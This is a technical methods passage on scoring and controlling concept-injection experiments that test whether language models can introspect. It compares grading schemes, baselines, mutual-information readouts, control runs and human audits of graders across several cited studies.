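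## Relatedness compared with other ways of scoring

A hit on the ten-word test means that the grader found the answer closer to the target than to the other nine words. Some other injection studies require the answer to name the concept, some ask a grader whether the answer means the same thing as the concept, and some have the tested model pick from a list itself. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways, which provides the best evidence of how much the choice of criterion matters.

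### One set of answers, four scorers

Their study tested whether models that process images can tell an injected concept from something they see. In the main condition, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a plain grey image while injecting one of 150 picturable concepts, such as dog, cactus or globe. In the prompt, they told the model that they might inject "thoughts" and asked it for three short fields: the main object in the image, a yes or no on whether there was an injected thought, and one word for that thought.

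A trial succeeded only if the model answered yes, named the injected concept as the thought, and didn't also name it as the object in the image. A program can check the yes or no, but it's less clear whether a word names the concept, so the researchers used four scorers to decide.

The simplest method was exact matching, which accepts only the concept word itself. The second used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A small language model called MiniLM computed embeddings for the answer and all 150 concept names, and the answer passed if the target's name was the closest to it.

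The other two scorers were language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each received the target concept and the answer and had to reply SAME, RELATED or UNRELATED. SAME covered synonyms, plurals and specific kinds of the concept, such as "poodle" for "dog". RELATED covered things that were different but associated. Only SAME counted as a match.

The embedding rule is a forced choice with 150 options. Like the ten-word test, it picks the nearest word, however distant that word is. It can therefore accept a remote association and reject a close one. The answer "loyalty" counted as a match for dog, presumably because none of the other 149 concepts was closer, but "wolf" would not count, because wolf is also on the list.

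To check the scorers, one author labelled 307 pairs of concept and answer without seeing the automatic scores. Half of the pairs came from answers that at least one scorer had accepted. The author labelled 83 pairs as the same, 116 as related and 108 as unrelated. The table compares the scorers with these labels, counting "same" as a match and the other two labels as non-matches. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

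| Scorer | Pairs compared | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 307 | 0.92 |
| Qwen grader | 231 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss grader | 164 | 0.93 |
| Nearest embedding | 307 | 0.65 |

Exact matching accepted about 75 pairs, and the author agreed with all but one (a precision of 0.99). It missed nine of the author's matches (a recall of 0.89), including "cacti" for cactus and "world" for globe. The embedding rule missed only about three matches (a recall of 0.96), but it accepted about 45 pairs that the author did not (a precision of 0.64).

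The two graders' slight lead over exact matching means little, because each grader scored only some of the 307 pairs. Exact matching also had unusually favourable conditions, since the concepts were concrete nouns, mostly singular, and the prompt asked for a single word. Exact matching would do worse on the long answers in Lindsey's detection experiment, such as the one about concealment.

The author labelled answers by the same rules that the graders were given in their prompt. The high kappas therefore show that the graders applied these rules much as a person would, but they don't show that the rules are right for a claim about introspection.

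When the comparison kept all three labels, kappa fell to 0.87 for the Qwen grader and 0.78 for gpt-oss, so the graders were less reliable at separating related answers from unrelated ones. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a study of steering, found a similar problem when it compared a model's ratings of 1,200 texts, on a scale from 0 to 2, with its authors' own. In 176 cases, the human rater rated the text as weakly related to its instruction and the model rated it as strongly related.

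### Leniency and the steering-only baseline

An injected concept can appear in an answer just because injection pushes the model towards the word. To measure this, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues repeated the injection but didn't mention injected thoughts in the prompt. They asked for the main object in the image and "the first single word that comes to your mind right now". The steering-only baseline is the share of these answers that name the concept.

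| Scorer | Asked about injected thoughts | Asked for any word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest embedding | 34.7% | 15.3% | 19.4 points |
| Qwen grader | 33.3% | 5.3% | 28.0 points |
| gpt-oss grader | 32.0% | 4.7% | 27.3 points |
| Exact matching | 31.3% | 3.3% | 28.0 points |

The choice of scorer hardly affected the main result, but it changed the baseline almost fivefold. Exact matching accepted 47 of 150 trials in the main condition and 5 of 150 in the baseline, while the embedding rule accepted 52 and 23.

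The two prompts probably produce different kinds of answers. A model asked for any word can respond to the dog vector with "loyalty", and nothing else in the scoring excludes that answer. In the main condition, the model must first report an injected thought. When it does and gives a word that fits, that word is usually the concept's own name.

A lenient scorer can therefore make a real effect look smaller. The question about thoughts raised the success rate more than ninefold when answers were scored by exact matching, but only slightly more than doubled it when they were scored by embedding. In another study, a lenient scorer could make an effect look larger if the main prompt produced the loose associations and the baseline did not.

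The researchers recognised the problem and reported the baseline by exact matching or by a grader. But their abstract compares a main result of 35%, scored by the embedding rule, with a baseline of 3%, scored by exact matching. When both are scored the same way, the figures are 31% and 3% by exact matching, or 33% and 5% by the Qwen grader. The mismatch makes little difference for Gemma but matters more for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which they also tested. That model's 10.0% by embedding looks level with its exact-match baseline of 10.7%, but its 6.0% by exact matching is below the baseline.

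The embedding rule's 64% precision in the audit can't be used to correct these scores, because the audit used a different mix of answers, with many more loose associations. At that precision, only about 33 of the rule's 52 successes in the main condition would be right, but the Qwen grader accepted 50.

The ten-word test is probably more lenient than the embedding rule, because an answer has to beat only nine other words instead of 149. The Qwen grader's labels for 2,569 distinct pairs of concept and answer give a rough idea of the difference. It called 236 pairs the same and 774 related. A ten-word grader that picked the target for all 1,010 would accept more than four times as many pairs as a scorer that required the same meaning. Hit rates would differ by less, because each pair counts only once here however many trials produced it, and the most common answers may well be exact names.

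Lindsey's ten-word prompt also resembles the steering-only one, because it asks for a word without asking whether the model notices anything. Its answers may be the kind of loose associations that the four scorers disagreed on most.

### Counting words instead of judging answers

Lederman and Mahowald used Claude 3 Haiku as the grader. It received the question, the full response and the target, and filled in six fields: whether the response was coherent, whether the tested model claimed to detect a thought, whether the target word appeared, whether the model identified the concept, which came first, and whether the model showed awareness that the concept was on its mind.

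For identification, the grader's instructions were to accept anything in the same "semantic neighborhood". The prompt's examples of correct answers include "cold" for snow and "animal" for deer. Both would count only as RELATED under the vision-language study's rules, so the two studies' identification rates aren't directly comparable, even though both gave the grader the target.

One experiment used a search for the concept word instead, because the grader is lenient. The experiment tested whether naming the concept depends on continuing the injection during the reply. Leniency is a particular problem for such a comparison because the grader can give credit for vague answers in both conditions and hide a difference between them.

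A word search compares the two conditions fairly only if the model uses synonyms equally often in both. If stopping the injection made the model say "concealment" more often instead of "secrecy", the search would exaggerate the fall in naming. Reporting a strict grader's score alongside the word count would reveal this.

The lenient prompt also affects one of their arguments. They reason that if a model had access to the content of the injection, its wrong guesses would be related to the injected concept, and they find that the wrong guesses are unrelated. But the prompt let the grader mark a guess as wrong only if it had "no semantic connection" to the target. Related guesses were counted as correct, so the wrong ones were bound to look unrelated.

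This doesn't overturn their finding, because even with near misses included, the correct category was at most 13.9% of Qwen's coherent answers at any layer, and most of the wrong guesses were the same stock word. But we can't tell from the grades how many of the "correct" answers were related guesses. A three-way grader would have counted those separately.

### Telling the grader the target

With Lindsey's yes-or-no prompts, the grader judges more than which concept the response names. It receives the question, the response and the target word, and may reason before answering YES or NO. For the detection experiment, the prompt includes sample responses with the target filled in. If the target is bread, "I find myself being drawn to the idea of bread" should pass, but "Yes, I detect a bread" should fail because it suggests the model is detecting an object rather than a thought. A response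 that begins with the target word should also fail, because the model has to report detecting a thought before it names the word.

On the ten-word test, all three responses would count as hits, since each is most related to "bread". The test can show which concept an answer is about, but not what the answer says about it. This matters less in Lindsey's ten-word experiment, where answers are at most five tokens long, but the test would be a poor replacement for the yes-or-no grader in the detection experiment.

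Research on question answering suggests that giving the grader the target can make its judgments much more accurate, though it could also influence how the grader reads a vague answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared several graders with a program that could check a small Qwen model's answers to hard mathematics problems. It measured each grader's agreement with the program using Scott's pi, a statistic much like kappa. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 when it was given the correct answer, but 0.72 when it had to work out whether an answer was right without it. Even a grader with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when given the correct answer.

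The task was easier for those graders than for Lindsey's, because two mathematical answers are either equivalent or not, while "closely related" has no fixed boundary. For short factual answers, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that graders without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers. Graders with a reference are limited by what it leaves out, so they may reject a correct answer that is less specific. In an injection experiment the reference is a single word, so the prompt has to specify which other words are acceptable.

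A yes-or-no grader also has no known chance level. In Lindsey's control trials, which had no injection, the released models never claimed to detect a thought. This is good evidence about the models, but it doesn't show how often the grader would accept the wrong concept when a model did claim to detect a thought. An experimenter can measure that by giving the grader real answers paired with the wrong targets. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this with their embedding rule, scoring each answer against an unrelated concept, and found no successes in 150 trials.

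The experimenter could combine this check with the ten-word list by asking the yes-or-no question separately for each word, without indicating which is the target. A clear answer should get one yes, and a garbled answer should get none. A vague answer like "nature" might get three or four, which would show that it is vague instead of scoring it as a hit or a miss. This requires ten grader calls per answer instead of one.

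Having a second model grade the same answers can show whether the scores depend on the quirks of the first model. *WaXup* (2026), a study of training models to introspect, compared two model judges that rated answers from 1 to 5. They gave the same rating to 90.7% of answers on one benchmark and 94.4% on another, with weighted kappas of 0.86 and 0.93. The study also compared its ratings with human grades and embedding similarity. Such further checks are necessary because two judges can be lenient in the same way. For example, a second model given Lederman and Mahowald's prompt would probably also accept "animal" for deer.

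### Letting the tested model choose

Experimenters can also make scoring easier by restricting what the tested model writes. The vision-language study did this by asking for a one-word field. In one condition of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers start the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and the model finishes it. This separates whether the model can name a concept from whether it would report one without that opening, but the model still has to produce the name and a grader has to judge it.

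Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used no grader in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a vector for one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an opening exchange, removed the vector, and then showed the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and "no injection". They read the probability that the model assigned to each number instead of sampling an answer. They repeated this with the list in five shuffled orders and averaged the results.

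Because the list order changes, the model has to connect the concept with its current number, and a tendency to say "bread" is not enough. But the list still supplies the concept's name, so the task tests recognition rather than recall.

Chandak and colleagues found that giving a model options to choose from makes a large difference on exams. On the mathematics problems, multiple-choice results agreed poorly with the program's verdicts on free answers (Scott's pi of 0.26), and in 85% of the errors the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer. On many exams the options also give clues. A small model trained to guess from the options alone scored 41% on a test where chance was about 10%. The nine-concept list avoids such clues because the options are always the same and each is correct equally often.

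### Mutual information

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues arranged their results in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each injected concept and a column for each concept the model could choose. They summarised it with mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The formula is

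I = Σ P(*i*, *j*) × log₂[P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) × P(*j*))]

Here P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the experimenter injects concept *i* and the model chooses concept *j*. P(*i*) is the overall probability that the experimenter injects *i*, and P(*j*) is the overall probability that the model chooses *j*. If the choice is unrelated to the injection, P(*i*, *j*) equals P(*i*) × P(*j*), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero.

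Suppose there are only two concepts, bread and snow, each injected half the time, and the model chooses correctly in 90% of trials. Each of the two correct combinations then has a probability of 0.45, and each of the two wrong ones 0.05. If the choices were unrelated to the injections, all four would have a probability of 0.25. The mutual information is

2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

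| Model's behaviour | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses correctly | 100% | 1 bit |
| Chooses correctly in 90% of trials | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Always chooses "bread" | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always chooses the wrong concept | 0% | 1 bit |

The third row shows an advantage of mutual information over accuracy, since a model that always gives the same answer gets no credit. The last row shows a limitation. A model that always says "snow" for bread and "bread" for snow is wrong every time but gets full credit, because mutual information measures only how well the choices distinguish the concepts.

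With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The highest value the researchers found was 1.66 bits, or 52% of the maximum. This is probably somewhat inflated because it was the best of 24 prompts. The prompt that correctly described the injection gave 0.61 bits, which rose to 1.05 when the researchers added a document arguing that models can introspect.

The table behind the 1.05 bits shows how uneven the results were. On average, the model put about 30% of its probability on the correct concept, where chance would be 11%. Nearly three quarters of this came from just two concepts:

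| Injected concept | Probability of choosing it when injected | Average probability over all nine injections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

The model almost always chose "programming" correctly when that was the injected concept, but it often chose it for other concepts too. A choice of "love" was therefore better evidence that love had been injected, even though the model was correct less often on that concept. An experimenter could make the same table for the ten-word test by dividing how often the grader picks a word when it is the target by how often it picks that word whenever it is on the list.

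Before calculating mutual information, the researchers removed "no injection" and rescaled the other nine probabilities to add up to 100%. If the model gave 98% to "no injection", 1.6% to programming and 0.4% to the other concepts combined, programming would have 80% after rescaling. A model that would almost always deny the injection if asked could therefore still score well.

The researchers also read the probabilities at layer 62 of 64, using a technique that translates a middle layer's activations into next-token predictions. The mutual information was close to its peak there and fell in the last two layers, so the model's actual answers would carry less information than reported. Lederman and Mahowald object that such a result shows only that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Their method is better at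 finding information inside a model than at testing whether the model can report it.

Estimating mutual information takes more data with single answers than with probabilities, because random differences between rows look like information. With nine concepts and ten answers for each, a model that guessed at random would appear to convey about half a bit. A matrix for all 50 of Lindsey's words would need thousands of trials, so grouping the words into a few categories would be more practical.

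### Choosing a place instead of a concept

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, had Llama 3.1 8B choose among ten numbered sentences instead of ten concepts. They injected a vector into one sentence, asked the model which one, and took the number with the highest probability as its answer. They repeated this for each of the ten sentences in a set, so a model that always answered "3", or always picked the most unusual sentence, would score exactly 10%.

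The model found the right sentence in up to 88% of cases when the injection was at layer 2, but did no better than chance from layer 11 onwards. With 500 answers at each setting, a score of 88% can't be luck. A general tendency to answer "yes" after an injection can't explain the score either, because the task isn't a yes-or-no question.

Asking a model to find the sentence where a vector was added avoids having to decide what counts as related, but it doesn't test whether the model can identify the concept. A model could find the sentence every time without knowing whether the vector stood for origami or betrayal. The method suits a claim that a model can detect where something has changed, while the ten-word test concerns what the change was about.

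### Which method suits which claim

An experimenter can score the same stored free-text answers with exact matching, a three-way grader and the ten-word test, with little extra work. If the scores are close, as they were for Gemma's main result, the definition of a match hardly matters. If they differ as much as they did in the steering-only baseline, the experimenter has to decide which definition fits the claim and use it for both the main condition and the baseline.

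| Method | What it credits | Typical error | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word matching | The target word itself | Misses synonyms and irregular plurals; in long answers, also counts denials that contain the word | One-word answers; counting mentions |
| Yes-or-no grader told the target | A report of the target or something "closely related" | Accepts more or less depending on the prompt and grader | Long answers where it matters what the model says about the concept |
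| Three-way grader told the target | The same concept, with associations counted separately | Is less reliable at separating related from unrelated answers | Claims that a model can name the concept |
| Nearest text embedding | Any answer closer to the target than to the other concepts | Accepts loose associations, especially in baselines | A quick check that needs no grader |
| Ten-word relatedness test | Any answer the grader finds closer to the target than to nine distractors | Accepts vague answers and some garbled ones | Claims that answers carry some information about the concept |
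| Tested model chooses from a list | A higher probability for the right option | Tests recognition instead of naming; favours certain options | Finding what a model can distinguish when its probabilities are available |

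## Control runs on the tested model

Suppose the tested model answers "sugar" after an injection of the sugar vector, and the grader picks "Sugar". The grade is correct, but it doesn't show why the model gave that answer. If the sentence was "The recipe called for two teaspoons of vanilla extract", it could have prompted the answer even without the injection. "Sugar" could also be a word the model often gives, or one it gives whenever something disturbs its activations. Or the vector may have made the word more likely without the model detecting anything about its own state.

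The grader receives the same five letters in every case, so better grading can't distinguish these explanations. The experimenter has to change something about the tested model's run and see whether the hit rate changes.

### Six runs and what they predict

The table uses assumed hit rates: 50% for "sugar" in the main run, and the 10% that answers without information about the target would score. Everything not named in the second column stays the same.

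| Run | What changes | The sentence suggests the word | The model says it by habit | Any disturbance brings it out | The vector makes the word likelier | The vector has an effect only if the prompt asks about thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | There is no vector | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Random vector | A random direction of equal length replaces the sugar vector | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
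| Different concept | The denim vector replaces the sugar vector | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Shuffled targets | Answers from other trials are scored against "sugar" | 10% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Any word | The prompt asks for a word without mentioning thoughts | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Suggestion | Text about sugar replaces the vector | High | High | High | High | High |

The run without injection should use the same sentences and ten-word lists as the main run. If its average over all 50 words is clearly above or below 10%, the lists or the scoring are faulty. Lindsey describes no such run for the ten-word test and instead compares the results with the theoretical 10%.

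A random vector may disturb the model less than a concept vector of the same length. In Lindsey's detection experiment, random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model reported an injected thought in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. A random vector may change nothing just because it points in a direction the model is insensitive to, so the vector for another concept is a stricter control.

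Lindsey used this stricter control in an experiment on unintended outputs. Lindsey put a word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if Lindsey had injected the bread vector on the earlier sentence. To check that this depended on bread, Lindsey also injected the vector for a random other word. When comparing models, Lindsey measured the effect against whichever control, no injection or the random word's vector, had led the model to call the word an accident less often. The ten-word test could similarly report the hit rate minus the higher of its control rates.

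Shuffling the targets takes less compute, because it needs new grader calls but no new answers. The experimenter pairs each answer with the target and list from another trial. But each answer stays with its original sentence, so this run can't detect a word that the sentence suggested. Injecting a different concept can, because it leaves the sentence unchanged.

### When the model says "apple"

In the study by Lederman and Mahowald, the stock answer "apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses. It was also the most common wrong guess of Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%. The word accounts for only 0.003% of the text in a large collection of film and television subtitles. The pattern also appears in a closed model. When the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 reported a thought in trials where Lindsey had injected nothing, its most common choices were "apple" and "elephant".

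Lederman and Mahowald's grader could mark "apple" as wrong. A ten-word grader has to match it to something, and Lindsey's pool offers several candidates. An apple is close in kind to vegetables, grows on trees, contains sugar, and is a food like bread and milk. The grader might even think of the company and choose "Phones". Suppose it prefers these words in that order and guesses at random when none of them is on the list. A model that said "apple" in every trial would get these scores:

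| Target | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Vegetables | 100% |
| Trees | 82% |
| Sugar | 66% |
| Bread | 54% |
| Milk | 43% |
| Phones | 35% |
| Each of the other 44 words | 2.7% |

These scores still average 10%. But an experimenter who tested only the four foods, with distractors drawn from all 50 words, would report a hit rate of about 66%, even though each of the grader's choices could be defended.

If the model also says "apple" without an injection, the control run will produce the same table of scores. Subtracting one set of scores from the other will then leave no difference to attribute to the injection. Reading the control answers would reveal the problem sooner.

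A control run can reveal a model's default word only if the prompt makes the model name a word. On the detection prompt, Lederman and Mahowald found no false reports in 30 runs of Qwen without injection, and the probability of "apple" never rose above 0.014% at any layer. A control run on that prompt would have contained no "apple" answers. Qwen defaulted to "apple" only after an injection, when it claimed to have detected a thought and had to say what it was about. The ten-word prompt always asks for a word, so its control run is more likely to reveal such a default.

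A control run without injection may not be enough. When asked to "Name a word" without injection, Llama gave "apple" a probability of 0.01% and "Cloud" a higher one, yet "apple" was its most common wrong guess under injection. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that injection itself may make the word more likely. Something similar may happen in Qwen. They asked it "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" while injecting concepts such as "editor" and "winner". It said no without injection but yes in 22.7% of trials with it. If a disturbance brings out the default answer, the experimenter needs to inject a random vector or a different concept to detect this.

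### Changing the question

Asking the model for any word, instead of what it is thinking about, shows how much of the hit rate depends on asking about thoughts. Lindsey imagines a model whose neurons have been stimulated so that it tends to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model naturally begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The sentence is true, but the model need not have recognised anything about its state before finishing it.

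For the ten-word test, the experimenter could inject the same vector on the same sentence but change the instruction to "Read the line below, then say a word". If the hit rate stays at 50%, the reference to thoughts contributed nothing. If it falls to 10%, the model uses the injected information only when the prompt refers to thoughts. The vision-language study found a similar fall, from 31% to 3% by exact matching, although its main prompt also explained the injection.

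The wording of the control matters a great deal. Lederman and Mahowald measured the probability that Qwen's first word would be "apple" after various prompts, without any injection:

| Prompt | Probability of "apple" |
|---|---|
| Name a word. | 96.9% |
| Say a word, any word. | 68.0% |
| Name a noun, any noun. | 35.2% |
| Say a word. | 21.3% |
| Pick a random word. | 2.4% |
| Name the first word that comes to mind. | 2.1% |
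| What word are you thinking of? | below 0.01% |

With "Name a word", an injected concept would have to overcome a default answer with a probability of nearly 97%. The vector might make "bread" far more likely, yet the model would still hardly ever say it. The baseline would then be too low, so the question about thoughts would seem to add more than it does. An experimenter should try several wordings and avoid any with a strong default answer.

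Prompt length can also distort the comparison. Lederman and Mahowald injected Qwen and asked it whether another model had received an injection. At some early layers, it answered yes much less often than when asked about itself. In an earlier version of their paper, they took this as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. But the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they used a similarly long prompt about Qwen itself, Qwen also answered yes less often at those layers, and the researchers lost confidence in their interpretation. A shorter prompt about another model restored part of the gap.

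Their other controls kept the framing of the experiment but asked about something false. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it had hands it could feel, and in 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported an injected thought more often than it made either false claim at that layer, so this kind of false agreement can't account for all of its reports of injected thoughts. But the controls show that an injection can make a model agree to odd claims that resemble the real question, even when its answers to plain factual questions hardly change.

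### Stopping the injection before the answer

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the detection experiment on Qwen with an injection that ended on the last token of the user's message. They wanted to find out how much naming depends on the vector staying active during the reply.

Qwen still reported an injected thought about as often as before, but it mentioned the correct concept much less often, especially when the injection was at a middle or late layer. The drop was statistically significant from layer 50 to layer 90, but not from layer 20 to layer 40. The researchers concluded that the model doesn't settle on a concept when it detects the injection, and that continued steering helps it produce the right word later.

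The timing of the words suggests that the model started from a default answer and moved to the injected concept only if the vector had enough time to take effect. With continuous injection, "apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 words at layer 35.

Lindsey's ten-word test already injects the vector only on the sentence, and its five-token limit keeps the model from rambling until the concept appears and then naming it. The best layer for Claude Opus 4.1 was in a region where stopping the injection sharply reduced naming in Qwen, but Claude's hits there can't come from a vector that was still being injected while it answered.

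The hits could still come from the sentence's altered activations, since the sentence is at the end of the prompt, very close to the answer. An experimenter could add an unaltered paragraph between the sentence and the answer to see whether the hit rate falls. The control runs would need the same paragraph, since extra text alone can change the answers.

### Suggesting the concept in words

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish an injected concept from one heavily hinted at in the prompt. In their "gaslight" condition, they did not change the activations and began the prompt with about twenty lines insisting on a concept, such as "You are obsessed with [concept]". They then gave the usual explanation of the experiment and asked the model whether the researcher had injected a thought.

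Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection in ordinary control trials. It reported one in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of trials with the suggestive text. The rates varied widely between concepts, but the text clearly produced more reports of an injected thought than the vector did.

The model may have had little choice, because neither of the two permitted answers described what had happened. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, manipulation of the prompt. With one version of this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

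| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added suggestive text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The injection made Llama more likely to report an injected thought, but also more likely to wrongly report a change to the prompt. When it reported either one after an injection, it chose the right explanation about half the time. It partly distinguished the two cases, since it reported an injected thought more than twice as often after a vector as after the text. But it also reported a change to the prompt more often after a vector, which left the prompt unchanged, than after the text. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is unusual, without detecting an intervention on their activations in particular. They don't conclude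 that the models are incapable of introspection.

A smaller hint had a different effect in Lederman and Mahowald's study. They replaced the model's usual first reply, "Ok.", with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." The hint didn't lead Qwen or Llama to report a thought when nothing was injected. When a concept was injected, the hint helped the models name it more than it helped them notice the injection. Qwen's rate of correct identification rose from 6.1% to 23.8% at layer 35, while its largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. These results don't contradict the other study's, because one word is a much weaker hint than twenty lines of insistence and the two studies used different models.

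In the ten-word test, suggestive text would almost certainly produce a high hit rate, because a model that has just read that only sugar matters will tend to say "sugar". This hit rate is a useful upper limit for the injection runs. If the model names a suggested concept in only 60% of trials, a hit rate of 50% with an injection is close to the best that the prompt and grader allow.

The suggestion run also exposes a limit of the copying task. A model could take "sugar" from text placed before the sentence, name it when asked, and still copy the sentence perfectly. Passing both tasks therefore shows that the injection didn't overwrite the sentence, but not that the model treats the injected concept differently from something it read elsewhere in the prompt.

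### The dispute over naming

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, consider naming the injected concept the less interesting half of the detection experiment. They argue that it is unsurprising for the model to be able to output "bread" after a bread direction is added at a late layer. Noticing the injection requires more of the model, which has to assess whether its internal state fits the context.

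Their measurements on Gemma 3 27B support treating detection and naming separately. Detection was best with injections at middle layers, while naming kept improving towards the late layers, where a vector has the most direct route to the output. They also found components that normally promote the answer "No". Resetting these components to their values without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming fell less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, when the model was given the start of a reply claiming detection and had to complete it.

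Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe the general worry that an intervention can produce an accurate report by a route that bypasses the state being reported. They recommend interventions that could lead to an accurate report only through that state. Naming does badly by this standard, because the bread vector both creates the supposed thought and makes the word "bread" more likely. They considered detection the better test, but later added that it might have the same problem.

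Lindsey, who also co-wrote *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, concedes much of this about the ten-word experiment and calls its result "not particularly surprising". Lindsey finds it more notable that a request phrased in terms of thoughts retrieves the right information, but considers even this modest, because models constantly select mechanisms to suit an instruction. The any-word run is therefore especially important for the ten-word test. If "say a word" retrieves the concept just as well, phrasing the request in terms of thoughts has no effect.

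In an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B chose the injected concept from a shuffled list after the injection had ended. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, the team's own summary by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, calls this stronger evidence against mere noise than the control questions. A general disturbance could make a model say yes, but it couldn't explain why the model chose the injected concept.

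Shuffling the numbers addresses the simplest version of the readout argument, but not Lederman and Mahowald's objection that an injection's effects can persist unrecognised, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues now accept. Their own results also give reason for caution, because under the prompt that gave the best identification of concepts, the model did no better than chance at telling injected runs from uninjected ones. Across their 24 prompts, the two abilities tended to rise together in this model (a correlation of 0.68), which they took as a sign of a shared capacity. In two larger models the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was significant.

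They also dispute the scope of the criticism by Singh and colleagues, which concerns whether a model monitors its own processing. They don't claim to have shown that, only that a model can report something specific about an intervention. Singh and colleagues found no detection in Qwen2.5-72B, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised the model's accuracy from 55% to between 79% and 94% by adding a background document to the prompt. No one has yet tested whether the signal they found could distinguish an injection from suggestive text.

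In the ten-word test, the model answers with the concept's own name, so any lingering tendency to say "bread" directly raises the score. The shuffled list protects better against this. An experimenter could add the same protection to the ten-word test by giving the model a numbered list after the sentence and asking for a number. The task would then no longer need a grader, though it would test only recognition.

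## Checking the grader against people and correcting the score

Control runs help explain why the tested model gave an answer, but their hit rates still depend on how accurately the grader scored the answers. An experimenter can check this accuracy by having people grade a sample of the same answers and comparing their choices with the grader's. This comparison also provides the error rates needed to correct the score.

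### Choosing the answers

The sample should include answers from every model, layer and strength, because a grader that handles clean words well may do badly on the fragments that strong injections produce. A random sample would contain mostly easy answers, so the experimenter should add extra answers from strong injections and extra answers for which the grader changed its choice when the words changed order.

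Oversampling any group distorts the error rates unless the experimenter weights the answers back to their true numbers. Suppose the grader scores 200 of 1,000 answers as hits. People would agree with 160 of those hits, and would also find the target in 40 of the 800 misses. The grader has found 160 of the 200 answers about the target, or 80%. An audit of 100 hits and 100 misses would find 80 answers about the target among the hits and 5 among the misses, so the grader would seem to have found 80 of 85, or 94%. Counting each audited hit as two answers and each audited miss as eight, to match the full set, brings the figure back to 80%.

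The recall figures from the 307-pair audit by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues are probably a little too high, because a match that every scorer missed was less likely to be sampled. The audit also included each distinct pair of concept and answer only once, so an experimenter correcting a hit rate would have to weight each pair by the number of trials that produced it.

### What the raters see

Each rater should see the tested model's answer and the same ten words in a new random order, with "none of these" as an extra option. Raters should not be told the target, the grader's choice or the injection strength. A rater who knows the target is "volcanoes" can read it into an answer like "warmth", and a rater who knows the grader's choice will tend to agree with it.

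The experimenter has to write the rules before anyone starts rating. The rules should cover whether "volcano" counts for "volcanoes" (it surely should), whether "kaleid" counts for "kaleidoscopes", and what to do with "warmth". Trying the rules on about thirty answers will expose gaps, and the experimenter should then leave those thirty out of the audit. Because raters can answer "none", the rules must also set how close an answer has to be, which determines what the corrected score measures. The score measures naming if raters can accept only words for the same thing, but something much weaker if they can accept any association.

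At least two people should label every answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The first two people's original labels are worth keeping, because how often they agree shows how clear the task is. If they agree on only 85% of answers, a grader that matches one of them 85% of the time is doing about as well as a person. The 307-pair audit had a single rater, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

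This work is quick when the answers are at most five tokens long. At ten seconds per answer, two people could each label the same 400 answers in a little over an hour.

### A kappa calculation

The table shows invented results for 400 answers, sampled in proportion from all settings so that they need no weights.

| | Raters chose the target | Raters chose another word | Raters chose "none" | Total |
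|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader chose the target | 135 | 1 | 24 | 160 |
| Grader chose another word | 15 | 49 | 176 | 240 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 | 400 |

Nearly all the false hits come from answers that fit no word on the list. The grader chose the target for 24 of the 200 such answers, or 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

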